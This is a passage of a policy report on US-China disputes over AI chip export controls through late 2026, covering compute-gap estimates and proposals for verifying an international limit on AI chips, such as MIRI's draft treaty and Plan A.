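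### Why Japan is a weak model for China

Japan gave in to most of the American demands partly because it depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. It did not respond to the 1987 tariffs by cutting off supplies that American factories needed. China does not rely on the United States for its defence, and it has already retaliated by restricting mineral exports.

The two disputes also concern opposite problems. In 1986 Washington wanted Japan to buy more American chips and charge more for its own. It did not object to Japan having advanced chips, because it did not expect to fight Japan. Today its aims include keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) describes a change in the industry's position as well: American chip makers demanded government action against Japan but did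 not want the trade war with China.

Still, the American negotiators of 1986 had a number that would satisfy them, whereas a government that aims to stay ahead can always find a reason for another restriction. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* argues that controls on China risk an escalating spiral unless they serve wider goals than being first in one field.

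A chip agreement could copy parts of this enforcement. Both governments could track the market share every quarter. Washington attached a separate penalty to each complaint and lifted part of the penalties when Japan complied, which gave Tokyo a reason to fix one problem before it had solved the other. The secret letter is an example to avoid, because a promise that neither side can quote in public is very hard to enforce. An understanding between Trump and Xi on chip sales would have the same problem if they did not put the numbers in writing.

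The price rise of 1988 is also relevant to any ceiling on AI chips, because existing producers can charge more when governments restrict the supply of something buyers badly want. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a ceiling but might earn more on each one, so it might oppose the ceiling less strongly than its sales figures suggest. AI companies and their customers would pay the higher prices, which would give them a reason to organise against the agreement, as the computer makers did.

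The European Community complained that the United States and Japan, in their 1986 agreement, had raised the price it paid for chips without consulting it. In 1988 a panel of GATT, the world trade body, ruled against Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries. The Europeans then negotiated price floors of their own. South Korean companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, had no such limits and used the high prices to expand. Samsung and SK Hynix, which grew out of Hyundai's chip business, now make much of the high-bandwidth memory that both Nvidia and Huawei need.

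## What Washington and Beijing have done and agreed on chips since 2022

Unlike historians of 1912 and 1941, people studying the chip dispute do not know what will happen next and cannot read what officials have told each other in private. The public record runs to early December 2026 and consists of rules, each government's summaries of meetings, and remarks to reporters. But it is enough to establish who moved first, how the other side responded, and which promises the two governments have kept.

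### Controls and answers, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued its first broad controls, requiring licences to send China advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and computers containing them. A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, which were powerful but had slower connections. In 2023, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, closed that gap by dropping the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has plenty of memory but much less computing power.

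Beijing's first responses were small. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. From August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* describes sharp rises in gallium prices and a rush to find suppliers outside China. Chinese officials also tried to bargain at talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, where they tied progress to the removal of the chip controls, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

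On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced another round of export controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which covered high-bandwidth memory for the first time. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day, so it must have prepared the ban in advance.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that for the next eighteen months companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

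### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, during the tariff war, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China. It reversed that decision in July as part of the deal over rare earths. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

Much the same happened with the H200, a far more powerful chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales. The new policy, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a review of each case, on several conditions:

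- China and Macau together could receive no more than half as many units of a chip as the exporter had shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000, the limit would be 200,000.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.
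- The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The laboratory test is the closest thing yet to an inspection of AI chips. It measures what a chip can do before it leaves the country, but does not track where the chip goes afterwards.

This time Beijing resisted the sales at first, then let a small number of Chinese technology companies buy limited quantities. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China despite its American licences, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

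A sale of AI chips to China therefore needs permission from both governments, and they have rarely given it at the same time. This weakens the common argument, long made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that sales would make China dependent on American technology while bans push it to build its own (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). When Washington lifted its ban, Beijing restricted purchases so that Chinese companies would keep buying from Huawei and its domestic rivals. Perhaps the earlier bans had made Beijing wary of relying on American chips. If so, Huang was right about their effect, but lifting the ban came too late to reverse it.

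The episode makes chips a less valuable offer in negotiations. Soviet leaders in the 1980s would gladly have bought what CoCom withheld. China's leaders want only a limited number of foreign chips, and seem to want access to chip-making machines much more.

### The truce and the summits of 2026

The trade truce arose from a dispute over export controls. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, adding thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year and cut a tariff, while Beijing suspended the October controls and then its minerals ban.

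Neither government changed the main chip controls. Trump had suggested before the meeting that he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi, but said afterwards that they had not discussed it.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China promised to buy Boeing aircraft. Over that summit and the next, the two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade to choose $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs. The board covers only goods that neither side considers sensitive, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

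Xi went to Washington in September. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States had taken national security export controls "off the table". China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the visit and did not mention chip controls. Greer also said that nobody raised them in the talks on AI safety a few days earlier, although in 2024 Chinese officials had made them a condition of progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Korea Times, attributes this to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry. The analyst Paul Triolo adds that strong groups in both countries oppose any concession, so neither government would admit to making progress.

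The leaders extended the truce at about this time, but only to 10 January 2027. The original had run for a year.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Many of their data centres served Chinese customers over the internet. BIS had advised for years that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

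On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that treats such rentals as a controlled use. Supplying chips now requires a licence if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents access to more than a set amount of compute. The rule applies worldwide and continues to apply after delivery, so a data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs permission before it switches them to Chinese customers. Companies that use rented chips only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products in an online shop, can claim an exemption.

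Data centres that were already renting above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, unless the customer is American. A third part makes it harder for foundries to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to China, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

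BIS also says that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable, and the claims are hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice. But this position would help Washington in diplomacy, because it could say that it is enforcing an old control rather than breaking the truce with a new one.

### Why 12 million means about 750 chips

The rule sets its limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*.

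1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

TechCrunch rounded this to about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format. The H100 does half as many operations with 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same. BIS does not count the higher speed that Nvidia also advertises, 3,958 trillion operations per second, which assumes that the chip can skip half of its calculations because they involve zeros.

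Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit. The score does not count memory. An H200 has the same score as an H100 but holds and moves more data, which makes it better at running finished models. A Chinese company near the limit would therefore get more use from its allowance by renting H200s instead of H100s.

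A data centre just under the limit is small by the standards of leading AI laboratories, which had clusters of 100,000 chips two years ago. Running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it would take more than two years to do the amount of computing that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It could still run existing models for many customers.

The limit treats data centres that share work over a network as one. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten separate sites might stay within the rule, but it could not easily use all 7,000 to train one model. The rule therefore restricts training models more tightly than running them. Its effect will depend on whether data centres know who their customers are, since a company with Chinese owners could rent through an intermediary.

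### Beijing's answer

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the AI talks with China. On 10 November he had called for a "constructive relationship" with Beijing.

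American politics helps explain the timing. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Chinese executive whom American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and Huang has said he did not believe she was a spy. The election loss and the resignation both strengthened supporters of tighter controls. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump.

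In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi promised an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures.

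But on 24 November, three days before its suspension of the minerals ban was due to end, the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting it lapse, which would have required no new announcement. Around the same time, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets, partly fulfilling the promise made in May. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted to do. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that Xi wants calm abroad before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

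The next day Washington announced plans for tariffs on countries it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity, including 20% for China, VOA reported. On 30 November China said it would require export licences for advanced humanoid robots and some of their parts from 29 December. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) presents the licence requirement as a response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots, not to the chip rule. But the requirement gives Beijing control over another product that Americans might come to need.

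Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to two House committees on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged, after previously denying it, that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. Huang did not say whether the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Two days later, senators questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

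### What the two governments have agreed

The table covers the main arrangements since 2024. It leaves out two unilateral decisions, the American permission to sell the H200 and China's minerals extension of November 2026.

| Arrangement | Written or spoken | Can the other side check it? | Kept so far? | Covers AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Written, in separate summaries | No | Unknown | No |
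| H20 sales and rare earths (July 2025) | Mostly spoken | Yes, from licences and shipments | Only briefly for the H20 | Yes |
| Trade truce (Busan, October 2025) | Written, in separate accounts and notices | Mostly | Mostly, but Beijing alleges a breach | Existing controls left in place |
| Aircraft purchases (Beijing, May 2026) | Public pledge | Yes | Partly | No |
| AI incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Written announcements | Only after an incident | No known use | No |
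| AI dialogue (Washington, September 2026) | Written announcements | Yes, since both would attend | No session reported | No |
| Human control of military AI | Spoken only | No | Unknown | No |
| Action plan (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Written, in the Chinese summary | Not yet | Too early | No |

In Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither had any plan to let AI decide, and neither can inspect the other's command system. The promise was useful mainly because two rivals made it in public. They also reached a similar understanding on military AI in general, but it is weaker still because it appeared in no written statement. Military AI covers much more than nuclear launch, including drones that both armies are developing, so without a text the two sides may not agree on what the understanding covers.

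The incident channel is meant to let each government quickly warn the other about a serious accident or attack involving its AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel will be of little use unless officials decide in advance which incidents to report.

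The dialogue was due to hold its next exchange by November. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither government seems to have announced a working session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have counted the summit as the exchange.

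The two governments also publish separate accounts of what they agreed, which differ even in the names they use. After the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese list called the talks a dialogue on AI risks. That difference is harmless, but the governments also differ on the more serious question of whether the truce forbids new chip controls.

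The H20 arrangement is the only one in the table that directly covered AI chip sales, and it was among the shortest-lived. Most of the promises that have lasted concern ordinary trade or conduct that nobody can check.

### What the controls have done to China's compute

Estimates of the compute gap vary with what analysts count. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made several while arguing against H200 sales.

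| Measure | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | Epoch AI | Nvidia 5.9 million, Huawei 1.5 million |
| Computing power of those chips | Epoch AI | Nvidia ahead by about 26 to 1 |
| American lead in compute made in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | IFP | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 |
| The same, with unrestricted H200 exports | IFP | 1.2 to 1 up to 6.7 to 1 |
| Foreign share of China's AI server market | TrendForce | 34% in 2025, 21% in 2026 |
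| Share of China's advanced compute rented abroad by the end of 2027 | IFP | Nearly a third |
| Share of it smuggled | IFP | 7% |

An average Nvidia chip is more than six times as powerful as one of Huawei's, so counting chips makes China look much closer to the United States in computing power than it is.

The range of 21 to 49 in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* depends on whether Blackwell chips work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. They are faster with 4-bit numbers, but developers can use these only where lower precision does little harm. Epoch AI's ratio falls within the range. Both estimates cover a single year's production. The United States has accumulated about seven times as much compute as China, and this lead will grow if production continues at these rates.

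IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would remove most of the American lead in new compute, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and imports would add to its output. This is the best available estimate of what the controls achieve, but it compares two extremes. In January 2026 Washington allowed sales up to a cap, and Beijing then restricted purchases. Some of this year's gap is therefore due to Beijing's restrictions, and measuring the gap cannot separate their effect from that of the American controls.

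TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. Their share can rise without any growth in production, so it does not by itself show self-reliance, though people often cite it as evidence. If Chinese companies sold 66 servers one year and foreign companies 34, and foreign sales then fell to 17 while Chinese sales stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise from 66% to about 80%, but China would be buying fewer servers. Huawei's output has grown, but the share alone does not show by how much.

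The estimates most relevant to the November rule are those for rented and smuggled compute, which together make up about 40% of the advanced compute China was expected to have at the end of 2027. If Washington could cut off all of it, Chinese companies would have about three-fifths of what they had planned on, and the American lead would be around two-thirds larger. The rule will not cut off all of it, because companies can still rent below the limit and some data centres may get licences.

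IFP's 7% figure for smuggling looks low beside Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China in 2025. Part of the difference arises because IFP's total includes rented capacity outside China and is for two years later, when Chinese companies should have many more chips of their own. Even so, the two estimates are compatible only if smuggling slows or China's other sources grow very fast. Nobody outside the smuggling networks can say which is closer to the truth.

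### Why has the truce lasted?

One explanation for the truce is that Washington can withhold chips and the machines that make them, Beijing can withhold minerals, and each learned in 2025 that the other would do it. If this is right, the truce is fairly stable, because breaking it would hurt both sides, and it might grow into a wider settlement that includes chips.

The other view is that the truce lasts because the two governments have kept chips out of it. They can cut tariffs and sell aircraft because neither has to give way on the technology that matters most to it. On this view, the truce is little evidence of whether they could agree on chips, and trying to include chips might destroy it.

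Beijing has responded differently to three rounds of American controls. It answered the chip rule of December 2024 with a minerals ban within a day, and the ownership rule of September 2025 with rare-earth controls within ten days. When a rule in November 2026 threatened up to 40% of its future compute, it kept the minerals flowing. This is only a rough test, but it suggests that leverage is not the whole explanation, because the biggest threat did not bring the strongest response. Triolo had predicted in September that Beijing would retaliate strongly against any new controls by restricting rare earths, but so far it has not. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times, says Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce.

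The evidence that chips were kept separate from the truce is incomplete, though. As part of the truce, Washington suspended the ownership rule, a control that affected Chinese chip companies. Beijing's claim that the November rule violated the truce would also make little sense if it had agreed that chips were a separate matter. Its position seems to be that the truce allows existing controls but forbids new ones, which Washington has never publicly accepted. The two governments may have understood the truce differently, as the American and Japanese governments did with their secret 1986 letter about market share.

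Leverage also helps to explain why Beijing did not impose a minerals ban. Zhao adds that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. A ban is more useful as a threat, because carrying it out speeds up the search for substitutes. Beijing also loses little by waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before the licence deadline in February.

The two explanations therefore fit together. Each side's leverage gives both a reason to keep trading, and leaving the existing controls alone lets them do so without a political fight at home. But "stable" is too strong a word for a truce that the leaders first agreed for a year and then renewed for two months. The truce also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things."

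Congress may test the truce sooner. The proposed Match Act, which senators have added to the annual defence bill, would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt American limits on selling chip-making machines, including the older type from ASML that China still uses. Losing those machines, and the parts and servicing for them, would harm China's chip production, the source of the confidence Chan describes. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Meeks has promised more hearings on Nvidia.

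The minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and the licence deadline falls three weeks later. If BIS refuses most of the licences and Beijing still allows mineral exports, the case for separation will be much stronger. If Beijing halts the exports and Washington then relaxes the rule, that will show that the chip controls are negotiable, though under pressure and not as part of a shared limit. If everything is renewed for another two months with licences still pending, the question will remain open.

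## Whether a limit on AI chips could be checked

Neither government has publicly proposed a shared limit on AI chips, so no inspector has had to check one. But researchers have studied how inspectors might do it, and two groups have published detailed plans for an agreement. Some of the necessary checks need only inspectors who have been given permission, while others need equipment that nobody has built.

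### Battleships, missile launchers and chips

| | Battleship, 1922 | Missile launcher, 1972 | AI chip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival count it from outside? | Yes, in shipyards and harbours | Yes, by satellite | No, but a rival can estimate the number in a large data centre |
| How few places make it? | A few large shipyards in each country | A few arms plants | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and SMIC is its main Chinese rival |
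| How much of its use is civilian? | None | None | Most |
| Who owns it? | Navies | Armed forces | Mostly private companies |
| How soon does a fixed limit go out of date? | In 10 to 20 years, as aircraft carriers improved | In a few years, as each missile carried more warheads | In a year or two, as AI methods improve |

A limit on chips would be harder to check than a limit on warships in every respect except the number of places that make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it compares compute with data and algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can measure how fast chips run. Chips are probably the easiest part of AI to limit, but they are still harder to limit than battleships.

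Analysts have trouble even counting chips from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems and estimates that they made up only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits, and often corrects its figures. On 6 November 2026, it cut its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. This correction was small compared with Britain's overestimate of the German fleet in 1909. But Epoch already knew where Horinger was, and a treaty inspector would also have to worry about undiscovered sites.

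Private ownership of AI chips is a political problem as well as a technical one. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres this year, or 2% of the country's GDP. A president who accepted a limit on chips would be giving up these companies' property, whereas Hughes in 1921 offered to give up the government's own warships. The limit would also save the Treasury very little.

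### A draft treaty with very low limits

The stricter of the two plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's researchers think that building it with today's methods could well lead to human extinction, and they want a halt that might last for decades.

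Their draft limits the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single calculations that AI chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough to prohibit repeating the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could still use models that already exist.

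To enforce these limits, the parties would find the world's AI chips and gather them at monitored sites. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside those sites. The limit is this low partly because 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in about two years, if each ran at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By contrast, the American rule of November 2026 on rented compute starts at about 750 H100s.

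The draft also bans research that would lead to superintelligence by other routes, such as better algorithms. An executive council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other measures to disrupt the project.

Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that walked out could quickly start a large training run. MIRI's researchers considered a stricter version that would require dismantling the chips and the plants that make them, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a breakout. They chose the weaker version so that people could keep using today's AI.

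### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A allows far more. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released it in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous scenario. The group's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing make a deal in 2029, slow AI development, and pause it in 2035 at the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

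*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the chip rules. The two governments would jointly control new chips by telling designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies could still train and sell AI models there, under a limit on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries.

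According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A would also make companies publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations with the models would stay private. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had added since signing. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each might build its new centres in a third country within easy reach of the other. In the interview's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

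In Gan's model, the time left to respond to cheating shrinks as compute grows during a pause. Returning both countries to their old position would solve this problem, but Mongolia and Canada would have to accept buildings chosen partly because a neighbour could destroy them.

| | What it gives up under the draft | What it gives up under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| American government | Its lead over China | Much of its lead, and sole control of new data centres |
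| Chinese government | Any secret programme, and its chance of overtaking | Any secret programme, and sole control of new data centres |
| AI developers | Larger models and research into better methods | Trade secrets and the freedom to race |
| Chip makers | Free choice of customers, and probably many sales | Free choice of customers |
| Other countries | Large AI projects of their own | A full vote on the rules |

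Washington gives up more compute in both plans because it has more. *Introducing Plan A* argues that this is why Beijing might agree, since an enforced tie is better than losing. Beijing would mainly give up secrecy. Foreign auditors would enter Huawei's data centres and SMIC's plants, and Chinese companies would have to declare chips they had smuggled in. The companies would be very unlikely to do so unless Washington promised not to punish them or their suppliers.

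### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the inspectors' job into four questions. Did each declared computation happen as its owner claims? Did it follow the rules? Does the declared work account for everything the chips in a known data centre did? Is anyone hiding other chips? The working paper, led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and covers projects that use thousands of chips for months.

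The table combines their assessment with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* by Ansari (2026). Ansari rates 20 methods by how ready they are.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips from the factory | Sales records and a short list of plants | A shared register, and inspectors at the plants |
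| National intelligence | Satellite images, power and heat readings | Known error rates, and a way to find small sites |
| Inspection | People who can count chips and install cameras | Permission to enter |
| Declarations of use | Cloud companies' billing records | A computer both sides trust for checking samples |
| Features built into chips | Activity counters and some security features | Meters that resist tampering by a government |
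| Interviews and whistleblowers | Long experience in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres. Developers can split work on one model across several small sites, which inspectors could miss if they looked only for very large buildings. New chips come from a handful of plants, so inspectors could record each chip as it left and follow it to its data centre, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk checked the loads leaving a Soviet missile factory.

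Sales records are less useful for chips already sold, because they show the first buyer but not a smuggler's customers. Intelligence agencies would have to look for the rest, and larger sites would be easier to find. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, as much as a small city. Training BLOOM, an older open model, drew about 150 kilowatts, based on Ansari's figure of 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car. Satellites and power records could therefore help police a limit on big clusters, but they would be useless for the draft's limit of 16.

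Even at large sites, power use alone does not show whether the computers are training AI or simulating the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often this method raises false alarms.

Human inspectors could settle many such doubts. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could begin inspections immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. They also describe chips that would report their location. A chip would reply to servers around the world with a message signed with a secret key, and the servers would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But if the owner extracted the key, another machine at the declared address could answer while the real chip ran somewhere else.

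### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare declared work with the work the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner provides a log covering 95% of them. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 280,000, so the owner could have broken the draft's limit in the unlogged hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours each month at this site, and more than 99.6% at a site ten times as large.

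The log could be false, so inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared computations and check that the results matched. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the models and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and no such computer exists.

Software can also estimate what chips are doing from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who disguises the work.

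A physical restriction may be harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips closely in groups of, say, 128, with only a slow link out of each group. A group could still run a finished model, because the link would only have to carry text, and a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. To train one large model together, the groups would have to repeatedly exchange corrections to it over these links. For a model made of 100 billion numbers stored at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes before compression. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the model or its users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

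The most exact method would put the inspector inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that report how much compute a job used without revealing the job itself. Ansari compares three designs for such a meter:

- Thousands of tiny blocks spread across the chip could each count down an allowance and stop the chip when it ran out.
- A guard processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip.
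- Engineers could adapt the activity counters already inside the H100. This would cost least but be the easiest to cheat, because owners can reach the counters through the chip's own software.

According to estimates Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and then another four years for enough chips to carry them. If they began now, inspectors could start relying on the meters between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then China may have more ways to make advanced chips without foreign machines, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed.

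Plan A's supporters are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one or two years, and 80,000 Hours puts its initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. One reason for the difference is that engineers could attach monitoring devices to existing servers without waiting for new chips. Baker and colleagues agree that this could work, but warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They expect the technical methods to remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a working paper on one such system, published so that readers can find flaws in the design before anyone tests it in a laboratory. One or two years therefore looks too short, although Plan A's deal is still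 more than two years away.

The least technical methods, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, could be used first. Thousands of people work on large AI projects, and any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use. The value of these programmes depends on how many employees know about the cheating and how loyal they are, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that even a very large workforce can keep quiet for years.

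### Would inspectors steal secrets?

There is less reason to fear that inspectors would gather targeting information at large data centres than there was at missile sites, because a research group already publishes the locations of many data centres. Theft of AI models is the more serious danger, because a trained model is a file, and someone who copies it gets the benefit of the whole training run.

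The usual reply is to let inspectors see only what they need. Counting chips or checking cables reveals little about a model. Baker and colleagues also propose exempting smaller projects and having both sides examine every monitoring device before it is installed in a data centre. These precautions would reduce the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified but not remove it. An inspector who repeats part of a training run must use the real code and data, so keeping them secret depends on the security of the shared computer.

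Plan A would instead require companies to publish their research. Inspectors would then have fewer secrets to steal, because the companies would already have disclosed them. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist publishing their research more than they would resist inspections.

No version of these checks would cover all military AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks some agreements could feasibly be verified but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. An army could comply with a limit on large data centres while keeping its drones hidden from inspectors.

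### Who would trust the other side's chips?

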